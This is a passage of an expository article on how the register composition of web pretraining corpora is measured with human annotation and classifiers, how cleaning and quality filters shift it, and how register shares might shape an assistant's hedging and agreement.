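Tagging programs make mistakes, and web text probably causes more of them than edited prose. If a forum user types "dont", a rule that looks for an apostrophe will miss the contraction and make the post seem less involved than it is. Worse, different programs make different mistakes. Lancaster University tells users of its analysis tool that full comparability with the 1988 dimensions requires output from Biber's own tagger. That tagger isn't freely available, and *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* criticizes such proprietary software as a barrier to reproducing results. Reinhart, Milička and Nieth all used free substitutes, so a difference of a point or two between their studies may not reflect a real difference between the texts. Within one study, researchers can address this by tagging everything with the same program. Nieth and colleagues did so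 even for a conversation corpus that was already tagged.

Short texts are a more serious problem for pretraining data. In a 50-word forum reply, a single "maybe" raises the rate of hedges from zero to 20 per 1,000 words. Nieth and colleagues found the counts stable from about 400 tokens, so many forum replies and product descriptions are too short to score individually. Researchers can pool short texts from the same source, but they lose the differences between writers. One of Biber's features, the ratio of different words to total words, depends on length even in longer texts, because writers repeat more words as they go on. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out this ratio for that reason.

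The dimensions also depend on the texts used in the factor analysis. Biber's 1988 corpus contains no web pages, so variation common only online could not have formed a factor. In *Register Variation Online* (2018), Biber and Egbert ran a new analysis on web documents, and its first dimension again contrasts oral, involved text with literate text. That contrast is probably safe to use on web corpora, but the other 1988 dimensions need more care. A score relative to the 1988 averages shows how a page differs from that corpus, not from the rest of the web.

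The last obstacle is computing time. One machine processing 1,000 documents a second, a speed chosen only for illustration, would need about 112 days to tag and count features in the 9.7 billion deduplicated documents behind Olmo 3. Developers could use many machines, or they could sample, since a few hundred thousand pages are plenty for estimating an average rate of hedging. But to change the register mixture of a corpus, they have to sort every document in it, which they do with trained classifiers.

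## Labelling registers across billions of web pages

Developers train a register classifier on pages that people have labeled, adjusting its parameters until its labels match the human ones. This method does not require Biber's list of features. The trained classifier can sort billions of pages, but it also picks up any inconsistency in the human labels. Ordinary web users supplied the English labels used to train the Turku group's classifiers.

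### How web users labeled the CORE pages

Egbert, Biber and Davies built CORE from 53,000 pages drawn at random from a larger collection of Google search results (*Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, 2015). In their first pilot study, raters chose a register from a list, but agreement was so low that the researchers switched to an online survey. It asked whether the text was originally written or spoken, then whether it had one author or several participants, and then what its purpose was. The answers led to a short list of subregisters.

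After ten pilot studies, the researchers recruited 908 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 11 cents a page. Each person first had to complete a seven-minute tutorial and classify a practice page correctly. Four people labeled each page. After the researchers dropped dead links and pages that were mostly pictures, 48,147 pages remained.

All four raters chose the same main register for 36% of these pages, and three of the four agreed on another 33%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Egbert and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 overall but varied a lot by register. It was 0.86 for Interactive Discussion, 0.82 for Lyrical, about 0.5 for Narrative, How-to-Instructions and Spoken, and just under 0.4 for Informational Description and Opinion. For Informational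 Persuasion it was only 0.26. One rater may see a hotel's page as a description of the hotel and another as an attempt to sell rooms.

Sales copy belongs to the register that people recognize least reliably, which is a problem for research on overconfidence and flattery. Estimates of how much forum text a corpus contains are probably much more trustworthy.

The number of hybrids depends on how one interprets disagreement among raters. The 12% figure for CORE counts only pages where the four raters split two and two. On another 18% of pages, two raters agreed and the other two each chose something different. Egbert and colleagues count both patterns as hybrids if the same combination occurs on at least 100 pages, which makes about 27% of the corpus hybrid.

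Seven of the 28 possible pairs of registers account for 92% of the even splits. This concentration may reflect real mixtures, but confused raters would also produce many of the same pairs, because most of these splits involve Narrative, Informational Description or Opinion, the most common registers. Egbert and colleagues call the hybrid categories exploratory.

### From labels to a classifier

Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues combined CORE with about 22,000 pages in Finnish, Swedish, French and Turkish and used 70% of the total for training. They started from XLM-RoBERTa Large, a model with 561 million parameters that its developers had pretrained on web text in 100 languages. They added a layer that gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 25 labels, and then fine-tuned the model on the labeled pages. If y is 1 when annotators gave the page a label and 0 when they didn't, and p is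 the classifier's score for that label, the penalty is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so the scores don't have to add up to one, and a page can get several labels or none. A page with a subregister label, such as Recipe, also gets the label of its main register.

Turning scores into labels requires a threshold. Suppose a sponsored review of a bookcase scores 0.62 for Opinion and 0.45 for Informational Persuasion. It is a hybrid at a threshold of 0.4, but only Opinion at 0.5. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and kept the one that gave the best results. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* uses the classifier to label the HPLT web corpus and reports English register shares at a threshold of 0.4. HPLT's developers also published the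 scores so that other researchers can choose a different threshold. Myntti and colleagues used the same 0.4 threshold to select text for their single-register models.

The usual measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the fraction of assigned labels that are right) and recall R (the fraction of right labels that the classifier assigns):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Across the five training languages, the classifier has a micro F1 of 77% and a macro F1 of 71%. Micro F1 pools all the labels, so common registers dominate it, while macro F1 gives every label equal weight. English has the lowest micro F1, at 72%, although it has by far the most training pages. This is probably partly because English is the only language with crowd-sourced labels.

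Accuracy also differs by register. In the study that split pages into segments, whole pages of Interactive Discussion were easier to classify than whole pages of How-to-Instructions. Lyrical and Spoken pages are so rare that classifiers trained on only one of the smaller languages did very poorly on them. Training on all five languages together largely solved this problem.

The classifier is less accurate in languages it wasn't trained on. When Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues trained it on four of the five languages and tested it on the fifth, the average micro F1 fell to 70%. In 11 other languages it averaged 66%, ranging from 51% in Japanese to 82% in Urdu. The Japanese test set has only 100 pages and the Urdu set 160, so these two figures are rough. Even so, a difference in register shares between two languages may just reflect how well the classifier works in each.

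The classifier also processes only the first 512 tokens of a page, while the median English page in the collection has about 800. If a blogger tells a long story and then gives a recipe, the classifier may never reach the recipe. The limit seems to matter less than one might expect, because a version that processes 2,048 tokens scored about the same. That version also ran much more slowly.

The classifier's main disadvantage compared with Biber's method is that it doesn't show which features led to a label, whereas a Dimension 1 score is a sum of known counts. The classifier might identify a recipe by its imperatives or by the word "tablespoon". If it relies on words like "tablespoon", it will partly sort pages by topic.

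### Why accuracy levels off below 80%

Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues also tried larger models and models with different pretraining, but none exceeded 77% micro F1. They suspect the labels are the problem. To test this, they used a program called Cleanlab to find pages whose label strongly conflicted with a classifier's prediction. It flagged 24% of the pages, and micro F1 on the rest rose to about 90%.

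This test is partly circular, since removing pages that classifiers get wrong is bound to raise their scores. The CORE raters' votes are better evidence. On 31% of the pages, no three of the four raters agreed, and a classifier is unlikely to label pages consistently when people disagree about them.

A classifier trained and tested only on hybrids reached 82%, but one trained on single-register pages reached only 55% on hybrids. Identifying a page's two registers is apparently not very hard once it is clear that the page has two. Unexpectedly, the hard part is deciding whether it does, so any estimate of the share of hybrids on the web probably depends heavily on the threshold for calling a page a hybrid.

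### X-GENRE and functional text dimensions

X-GENRE gives each page exactly one of nine labels. Taja Kuzman and her coauthors trained its classifier on CORE, GINCO (a Slovenian collection) and a collection by Serge Sharoff. In *CLASSLA-web*, Ljubešić and Kuzman (2024) report a micro F1 of 0.80 on pages from the same sources as the training data and 0.68 on pages from a different dataset. The lower figure is more relevant to pretraining because a new crawl always differs from the data used to train the classifier.

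Ljubešić and Kuzman used the classifier on seven web corpora of South Slavic languages, and it gave 92–96% of the documents a specific genre. This percentage measures coverage rather than accuracy, because the classifier has to choose a label even when a page fits none of them well. The ninth label, Other, is for texts such as exams and interviews. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes new versions of these corpora, which also have genre labels.

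Having fewer categories doesn't seem to help. When Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues converted their 25 labels to X-GENRE's, the scores barely changed. When they kept the 25 labels but put every hybrid into one "mix" category, the average fell from 77% to 72%.

Sharoff's own scheme, functional text dimensions, is closer to the continuous view of register. It describes a text by how similar it is to typical texts with different functions. A sponsored review could be close to both a typical review and a typical advertisement, without having to be classed as only one. Sharoff's dimensions start from what texts are for, unlike Biber's. According to Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, a later classifier for 18 of these dimensions reached an F1 of 82%. This doesn't show that it is better than the other classifiers, because the categories and test pages are different.

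### Labels from a large language model

Human annotation is slow and must be repeated for each new set of categories. Developers can instead have a large language model label a sample of pages, then train a small model to reproduce those labels, a method called distillation. In *ChatGPT: Beginning of an End of Manual Linguistic Data Annotation?* (2023), Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić tested whether a chatbot could replace human annotators in genre labeling. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues cite that work as a sign that large models can identify genres without training examples. In their own informal tests, however, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than their fine-tuned classifier, and they consider large models too slow to label a whole corpus.

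Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used distillation to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format. They gave Llama 3.1 405B the text and address of a page, descriptions of 24 formats in random order, and five worked examples of difficult cases. The model answered with a letter, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of the 24 letters. A model with 140 million parameters then learned to reproduce these probabilities. If q₁ to q₂₄ are the large model's probabilities and p₁ to p₂₄ the small model's, the penalty is

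−(q₁ log p₁ + … + q₂₄ log p₂₄).

When the large model gives two formats similar probabilities, the small one therefore learns to do the same. The small model first trained on a million pages labeled by a cheaper Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then on 80,000 labeled by the 405B model.

The small model chose the same format as the large one on 91.8% of test pages, and on 80.5% for the worst format. These figures aren't directly comparable with Henriksson's 77%, because they measure agreement with Llama rather than with people, cover only the 79% of pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident, and allow each page just one format. Llama's choices also depended slightly on the order of the categories and examples. When the researchers changed that order, Llama chose the same format as before on 97% of those pages.

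*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label the lines of 20,000 web documents as clean or as one of several kinds of low-quality text. Two people then checked 726 of the lines. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for one person and 0.60 for the other. Both saw the model's label before judging it, which tends to increase agreement. A small classifier trained on GPT-4o mini's labels had a micro F1 of 0.81 and a macro F1 of 0.66, so it added its own errors to the larger model's. These results are for quality labels, and agreement on register labels could be higher or lower.

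The choice of categories can also depend on which ones the large model can reliably distinguish. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. They also clustered pages by similarity, without using labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters' overlap with topic labels was 0.46, compared with only 0.13 for format labels. Developers who rely on automatic clusters are therefore sorting mostly by topic.

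*propella-1* (2026) is about annotating pretraining documents for several properties at once. Babbar26 (2026) is a dataset of web pages in five languages, annotated for genre and for which parts are main content and which are clutter, such as menus and advertising. Annotating both together makes sense because a classifier may misclassify a forum thread as a sales page if banner ads are left in the text.

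### Correcting a share for classifier error

Suppose a classifier labels 15% of a corpus as persuasive. The true share could be higher or lower, because the classifier misses some persuasive pages and wrongly labels others. Let s be the true share. The true positive rate t is the fraction of persuasive pages that the classifier labels as persuasive, and the false positive rate f is the fraction of all other pages that it wrongly labels as persuasive. The observed share is then

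observed = t × s + f × (1 − s) = f + (t − f) × s,

and solving for s gives

true share = (observed share − f) / (t − f).

With t = 80% and f = 5%, an observed share of 15% gives

(0.15 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%.

In a sample of 1,000 pages, 133 would be persuasive, and the classifier would find 107 of them. It would also label 43 of the other 867 pages as persuasive, for a total of 150. The corrected share is close to the observed one only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Of the 150 labeled pages, 29% would belong to other registers, and a model trained on "persuasive" text selected this way would be trained on those pages too. Experiments with single-register models therefore probably understate how much registers differ.

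The same error rates distort small shares much more:

| True share | Observed share (t = 80%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

A register with a true share of 1% appears almost six times as common as it is. Differences between corpora also shrink in the observed shares. Because t − f is 0.75, a true difference of 10 percentage points in persuasive text shrinks to 7.5 points.

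The correction depends on accurate error rates. In the example, the corrected share is 15.6% if f is 3% and 11.0% if f is 7%. Researchers can't work out t and f from an F1 score alone, so they need separate figures for each register, and those figures must apply to the corpus in question. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues point out that Common Crawl contains more commercial pages than Google results do, so error rates measured on CORE may be wrong for a pretraining corpus. If the formula gives a negative share and sampling error doesn't explain it, at least one of the rates must be wrong.

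A simple alternative is to label a random sample of the target corpus by hand. With 500 pages and a true share of 13.3%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. A classifier is still needed to sort the corpus, but not to estimate its composition. Neither method resolves disagreement about what counts as persuasive. With a kappa of 0.26, another group of annotators might arrive at quite a different "true" share.

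### Documents, tokens and overlapping labels

A register's share of documents can be very different from its share of tokens, because some registers have much longer texts. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 documents:

| Register | Documents | Tokens per document | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 200 | 150 | 20% | 3.2% |
| Research articles | 50 | 6,000 | 5% | 32.3% |
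| Everything else | 750 | 800 | 75% | 64.5% |

This corpus has four times as many product pages as research articles, but the research articles contain ten times as many tokens in total. Training loss is averaged over tokens, so token share better measures how much a model trains on each register. Document share better indicates how many separate situations the model encounters. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), the successor to the corpus that Myntti and colleagues used, reports register shares by document, while Wettig and colleagues report format shares by token, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

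Mislabelling a long document also distorts token shares more than mislabelling a short one. For a 20,000-token report, the Turku classifier chooses a label from the first 2.6% of the text, but all 20,000 tokens count toward that register. Excluding documents can also shift the shares. Myntti and colleagues dropped very short pages and those longer than about 300,000 words. The very long pages made up less than 0.3% of the data but were mostly Informational Description.

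When a page can have several labels, the registers' shares need not add up to 100%. If 50 of 100 pages are only Narrative, 30 are only Opinion, 15 are both and 5 have no label, Narrative has a share of 65% and Opinion 45%, for a total of 110%. The total is the average number of labels per page, so it would fall below 100% if unlabeled pages outnumbered the extra labels on pages with several labels. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each combination separately, such as "Narrative only" and "Narrative and Opinion". They could also split each multi-label page's tokens evenly between its registers, but a narrative blog post with one opinionated sentence would then count as half Opinion.

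Subregister counts need similar care, because a subregister's pages normally count toward its main register too. Myntti and colleagues list about 695 billion tokens of Informational Description but 781 billion of Description, one of its subregisters. A subregister counted this way can't be larger than its main register, so the two figures must cover different selections of pages, and dividing one by the other would not give a valid share.

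## Which registers pretraining corpora contain

Developers used to describe a pretraining corpus by listing its sources. Wettig and colleagues cite the Pile and RedPajama, early datasets that combined material such as Wikipedia, Reddit posts and books. A reader could guess the registers from such a list, since Reddit is mostly discussion and Wikipedia mostly exposition. As models came to need trillions of tokens, crawled web pages became the main source. The corpus in *Dolma* (2024) is 83.5% web text, 13.8% code, 2.5% reference material and 0.2% books, and web text can be in almost any register. According to Myntti and colleagues, an early audit of bias in C4, a cleaned web corpus, showed that filtering can skew the text that remains.

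Two newer audits give numbers for English web text. One uses the CORE registers and the other uses formats.

### Nine registers in HPLT v2

HPLT v2 is a corpus that a European research consortium extracted from Internet Archive and Common Crawl pages, mostly from 2012 to 2022. Myntti and colleagues list the number of tokens in each register of its English part. The table adds each register's rough share of the total 2,849 billion tokens. The last column, from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, gives the share of documents that have only that label.

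| Register | Tokens (billions) | Rough share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | 695 | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| Narrative | 545 | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Informational Persuasion | 421 | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Opinion | 416 | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| Interactive Discussion | 314 | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Machine Translation | 306 | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| How-to-Instructions | 100 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
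| Spoken | 32 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Lyrical | 20 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Another 23.6% of documents have several labels and 2.5% have none.

The token shares need some caution because the counts probably leave hybrids out. If each hybrid instead counted toward all its registers, the percentages would be shares of labels rather than of text, and the total should be well above 3.9 trillion tokens. That is the size *HPLT 3.0* gives for the cleaned English part of HPLT v2, and Myntti and colleagues used the larger version from before cleaning. Their total is only 2.8 trillion. Differences in tokenization could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

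The subregister Description, at 781 billion tokens, is larger than its parent, Informational Description. This may also be because the subregister count includes hybrids that the parent count omits.

Opinion has a much larger share of tokens than of documents. Some of this gap exists because the document column counts hybrids separately, but even among documents with exactly one label, Opinion makes up only about 7%. Sermons and opinion blogs may be longer than most pages, and cleaning could also contribute to the gap.

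Even if every figure is off by a few points, the registers differ a lot in size. The corpus contains about four times as much Informational Persuasion as How-to-Instructions. It also contains three times as much machine-translated text as instructions, although instructions are a large part of what people want from an assistant. This machine-translated text remained after the HPLT developers removed pages whose HTML code identified them as machine translations.

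### Twenty-four formats in Common Crawl

Wettig and colleagues used their tool, WebOrganizer, to label 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that they had already cleaned and deduplicated. The table shows each format's share of tokens in this corpus and in the text that two quality filters select from it. The number in parentheses is the filtered share divided by the original share, so a value above 1 means the filter increases the format's share.

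| Format | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% (0.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Content listing | 7.9% | 5.2% (0.7) | 1.6% (0.2) |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
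| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% (1.9) | 5.1% (1.4) |
| Organizational news | 3.4% | 2.6% (0.8) | 0.6% (0.2) |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% (0.9) | 3.1% (1.0) |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% (0.7) | 5.1% (2.0) |
| Spam or ads | 2.2% | 0.5% (0.2) | 1.4% (0.6) |
| Structured data | 2.1% | 2.8% (1.3) | 1.8% (0.9) |
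| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% (0.1) | 1.2% (0.7) |
| About page (organization) | 1.7% | 1.4% (0.9) | 0.3% (0.2) |
| About page (personal) | 1.1% | 0.2% (0.1) | 0.4% (0.4) |
| Truncated | 0.9% | 0.6% (0.7) | 0.2% (0.3) |
| Q&A forum | 0.8% | 1.2% (1.5) | 2.6% (3.2) |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% (0.8) | 0.3% (0.5) |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% (0.3) | 0.1% (0.2) |
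| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% (2.7) | 1.6% (2.8) |
| FAQ | 0.4% | 0.5% (1.3) | 0.9% (2.4) |

The two audits agree on some registers, which is reassuring because they used different categories, classifiers and crawls. Tutorials make up 3.6% in one audit, and How-to-Instructions make up 3.5% in the audit of HPLT v2. Comment sections and Q&A forums together make up 9.1% in the first, close to the 11.0% for Interactive Discussion in the second.

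The CORE and WebOrganizer schemes are only partly comparable. Personal blogs, the largest WebOrganizer format, fall under both Narrative and Opinion in CORE, and WebOrganizer has no category for machine translation.

Pages that look like a user asking an assistant for help are rare. Q&A forums, customer support pages and FAQs together make up 2% of the corpus. If a model learns how an answer sounds from such pages, a filter could easily double or halve the share of the corpus it learns from.

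To see how much a page's topic reveals about its format, Wettig and colleagues computed the normalized mutual information,

NMI = 2 I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F)).

H(T) and H(F) are the entropies of topic and format, which measure how uncertain each is for a random page. I(T; F) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It was about 0.10, so they are nearly independent, with exceptions such as documentation, which is often about software development. Topic weights are therefore a poor way to control register, since a developer who doubles the share of pages about health will generally get more health blogs, health news and vitamin advertisements in much the same proportions as before.

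### Extraction, cleaning and deduplication

Developers change the register composition well before they choose a mixture, usually as a side effect of other decisions. The HPLT v2 developers set their text extractor to leave out reader comments and tables because they wanted to avoid menus, footers and other clutter. The corpus therefore excludes arguments among readers under news articles. A camera's product page may lose its table of specifications but keep its promotional text.

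Extraction also affects formatting. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) compares formatting marks across corpora, including FineWeb, an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Only 0.12% of FineWeb's documents have headings marked with number signs, compared with 33.3% of the scientific PDFs that the Olmo 3 developers converted with a vision model. Web tutorials have headings too, but plain-text extraction usually drops the formatting that marks them. A model may therefore see headings mostly in academic papers, although they are just as typical of instructions.

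Cleaning rules remove text based on surface features such as length and keywords. In their FinerWeb-10BT paper, Henriksson and colleagues describe a FineWeb rule that drops a document if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. This removes menus, but it would also remove many poems, song lyrics and chat logs. Another common rule deletes any line that contains the word "javascript". Such lines are usually notices about browser settings, but on a programming forum they may be users' questions. The HPLT v2 pipeline discards documents under 500 characters, or about 80 words, so it removes pages that contain only a short question and a short answer.

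None of these rules mentions register, and their effects on register shares must mostly be inferred. Deduplication is an exception, because *HPLT 3.0* reports the most common subregisters before and after a change in method. The developers removed near-copies only within each crawl for HPLT v2, but across all crawls for the new version, except in English, Russian and Chinese. The most common subregisters changed from narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles to news reports and descriptions with intent to sell. The developers think deduplication is the likely cause. The same Wikipedia article appears in many crawls, so removing copies shrinks the encyclopedic share. However, they also retrained the register classifier and added many newer crawls, so deduplication may not explain the whole shift.

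Cleaning is also incomplete. Fluent speakers checked a sample of English documents from the new version and found leftover menus, cut-off text and similar defects in roughly 29% to 43% of them. In the FineWeb sample that Henriksson and colleagues labeled, 2.2% of lines were promotional or spam and 0.9% were legal or administrative. Some of these lines are on pages that a classifier would label as news or blogs, so a corpus contains more persuasive wording than its share of persuasive pages suggests.

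### What quality filters amplify

Quality filters have much larger effects. FineWeb-Edu's developers had a Llama 3 model rate the educational value of web pages, then trained a small model to reproduce the ratings. DCLM-fasttext is a simpler classifier that uses words and word pairs. Its developers trained it to recognize text that resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, Wettig and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion tokens or 15% of their corpus.

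The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext filters both increase the share of knowledge articles, academic writing, tutorials, nonfiction and Q&A forums. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of comment sections by about half, while DCLM-fasttext raises it by half and doubles the share of audio transcripts, probably because its classifier was trained on chats and gives high scores to pages that resemble them.

Adding up formats gives a total for each of the four broad registers. The grouping is rough and leaves out blogs, news and other formats that don't fit one register.

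| Broad register | Formats included | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | Product pages, spam or ads, organizational news and about pages | 18.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Interactional | Comment sections, Q&A forums, audio transcripts | 11.6% | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| Expository | Knowledge articles, academic writing, FAQs | 6.7% | 25.4% | 12.7% |
| Procedural | Tutorials, customer support | 4.4% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

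The unfiltered corpus has about 60% more persuasive than interactional text. After filtering with DCLM-fasttext, it has four times as much interactional text as persuasive text. Two developers who apply different respected filters to the same crawl could therefore end up with very different amounts of conversation and sales copy, without either having made a decision about register.

The web contains a lot of advertising, but either filter removes more than half of it, so persuasive pages are a small minority of the filtered corpus. This weakens the idea that assistants overclaim because they are trained on so much advertising.

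Format shares don't capture everything a filter changes. Wettig and colleagues compared models by their perplexity on ordinary, unfiltered pages. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a lower value means better prediction. A model trained on a random sample of the corpus scored 12.1, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 14.7. A third model, trained on randomly chosen pages with the same topic and format shares as FineWeb-Edu's selection, scored 12.9. Most of the increase in perplexity therefore comes from which pages the filter picks *within* a topic and format. For example, the product pages that pass may be unusually sober in tone, which a table of formats would not show.

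### The Olmo 3 data and HPLT 3.0

The Olmo 3 developers labeled their pretraining data, Dolma 3, by topic, using a simpler, faster classifier that they trained to reproduce WebOrganizer's labels. They then used the topic labels to weight the data mixture. Topic and format are nearly independent, so these weights probably had little effect on register.

The quality classifier that Ettinger and colleagues used, which follows the DCLM recipe, may have had more effect on the mix of registers. They divided each topic into 20 quality levels and sampled the better levels more heavily. If their classifier behaves like DCLM-fasttext, Dolma 3 has proportionally more discussion and less sales copy than Common Crawl. The data are public, so anyone with enough computing power could check this by running the format classifier.

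Sources other than the web increase the share of exposition in Dolma 3. Scientific PDFs make up 10.4% of the tokens in the initial pool and 13.6% of the final mixture, and web pages with mathematics rise from 0.4% to 2.6%. The PDFs have about 9,600 tokens each, compared with about 840 for a web page, so the training data contains long stretches of academic prose. An audit of web pages alone would understate the expository share.

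To protect privacy, the Olmo 3 developers sorted PDFs by something close to register. They used a language model to identify each PDF's document type, then removed PDFs that contained personal information if the type wasn't meant for the public. This rule removes bank statements but keeps conference papers that list their authors' names and employers. The step removed 4.9% of the PDFs then in the pool. It must have removed some documents in private registers, though few of these would have been on the academic sites where the crawl began.

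They also saved question-and-answer pairs and chat examples for phases after pretraining, partly because such data have an outsized effect on test scores, which makes other sources hard to judge. The text that most resembles an assistant's conversations is therefore concentrated late in training.

*HPLT 3.0* is much larger than its predecessor, with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, of which 16 trillion are English. In a random sample of the English documents, 33% are descriptions of a thing or person. Most other languages look different. Narrative, especially news, is usually the most common register and reaches 84% of documents in Nepali. In the larger European languages, Informational Persuasion often matches or passes it:

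| Language | Informational Persuasion | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 37% | 27% |
| Danish | 33% | 24% |
| French | 32% | 25% |
| German | 31% | 27% |

The South Slavic corpora in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* also vary widely in register. News makes up over 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts but 30–40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones, where promotional text is more common. Some of these differences may come from classifier error, which varies by language. Still, changing the mix of languages in a multilingual model's training data very likely changes the mix of registers too.

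### Text written by machines

Developers deliberately add text from language models to pretraining data, as the K2-Horizon team did. The HPLT consortium is also machine-translating high-quality English documents to get more text in languages that have little.

Crawlers also pick up machine-written pages by accident. The HPLT v2 developers removed only a limited amount of this text because it is still hard to detect. Their crawls mostly end in 2022, so the register counts above largely describe the web before chatbots became popular. Dolma 3 includes pages crawled up to the end of 2024, and HPLT 3.0 includes crawls from 2025.

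The CORE scheme has a category for machine translation but none for text written by a language model, so a chatbot's product review would still count as Opinion. The share of Opinion could stay the same while its wording became more like the dense, noun-heavy style that linguists have measured in model output. This makes it harder to use recent corpora to trace an assistant's tone to its pretraining text, because some of that tone may have come from earlier assistants.

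### What closed developers disclose

Developers of the leading models increasingly withhold their training data. Henriksson and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know even how much these developers use language models to prepare their text. Technical reports give some clues. Microsoft AI states the size of its corpus and its policy of excluding AI-generated pages, which indicates something about the text's origin but little about its registers. In Meta's long report on Llama 3, Wettig and colleagues found only a brief mention of classifiers that reduce "over-represented" kinds of web data. These classifiers could change the register composition a great deal or hardly at all.

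Outsiders can learn a little about the mixture of a private corpus from the model's list of tokens, which developers build from frequent sequences in a sample of text. Wettig and colleagues cite a method that works backward from these tokens to estimate the mixture. The method is probably better at distinguishing languages or code than at separating forums from sales pages, which use much the same words.

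Developers could publish register shares without releasing any text. The WebOrganizer classifiers are public and small, and a random sample of pages would be enough to estimate 24 percentages. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* similarly asks laboratories to include one of its formatting statistics in the data cards that describe their corpora. Until developers publish such figures, researchers can compare pretraining registers only for open models. A researcher who finds that one closed assistant hedges more than another can't check whether their pretraining registers differ.

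## Why the share of a register might change behavior

A quality filter can cut a corpus's share of sales pages by more than half, as both filters that Wettig and colleagues examined do. The simplest argument that such a change affects how an assistant talks has five premises:

1. Registers differ in how often their writers hedge, assert and agree.
2. A model learns these rates for each register.
3. The prompt often leaves open which register should follow.
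4. The model then falls back on the registers' rates, weighted by the shares it saw in training.
5. Post-training leaves part of this in place.

Each premise could also be only partly true, in which case the effect would be small.

### Rates of hedging, asserting and agreeing

Registers probably differ in hedging and asserting, since Biber found both hedges and boosters among the features of conversation. Agreement is harder to compare because it takes two people. Someone writing an encyclopedia article has nobody to agree with, and someone writing a sales page flatters readers without responding to anything they have said. A model could therefore learn to give way to objections mainly from interactional text or fictional dialogue. To measure how often people give way, researchers would have to look at pairs of posts instead of counting words.

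The training penalty gives a model a reason to learn these rates. Suppose writers in some register hedge 30% of their claims. Where a hedge could come next, the model gives it a probability p, and the average penalty is

−[0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p)].

Suppose writers use an expression 30% of the time in a given context, and a model assigns it probability p. The model's expected loss is −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p), which is 0.93 if p is 5% and reaches its minimum, 0.61, if p is 30%. Pretraining therefore pushes the model toward the writers' rate, whether or not that rate fits the facts.

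Base models come close to human rates on most of the features that Reinhart and colleagues counted. Milička and colleagues give an example from a memoir whose writer used to say "hope so" as a kind of apology in advance. The base version of Llama 3.1 continued in the same doubtful voice ("A kind of fear, really"), while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving". The example suggests that the base model had learned the register, but since both models had 500 words of the original text to imitate, it doesn't show what the base model would do if the register were unclear.

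### The mixture formula

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) offers a theory of how a model handles an unclear prompt. The theory assumes that every training document has a hidden property that makes it coherent, and that a model has to infer this property to predict the next token well. The proofs cover text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an unseen state behind each word. Real web text is much messier, so the theory is at best an approximation.

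If the hidden property is the register r, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r), summed over all registers r,

with p(r | x) proportional to p(r) · p(x | r).

Here p(r) is the register's share of the training text, and p(x | r) is the probability of the prompt in that register. Document shares are probably the better choice for p(r), since a prompt usually comes at the start of a text.

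Take a corpus with only two registers. Writers in register A hedge 30% of their claims, and writers in register B hedge 5%. If A has a 10% share and the prompt fits both registers equally well, the model should hedge 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5% of its claims. If the prompt fits B 100 times better, the probability of A falls to

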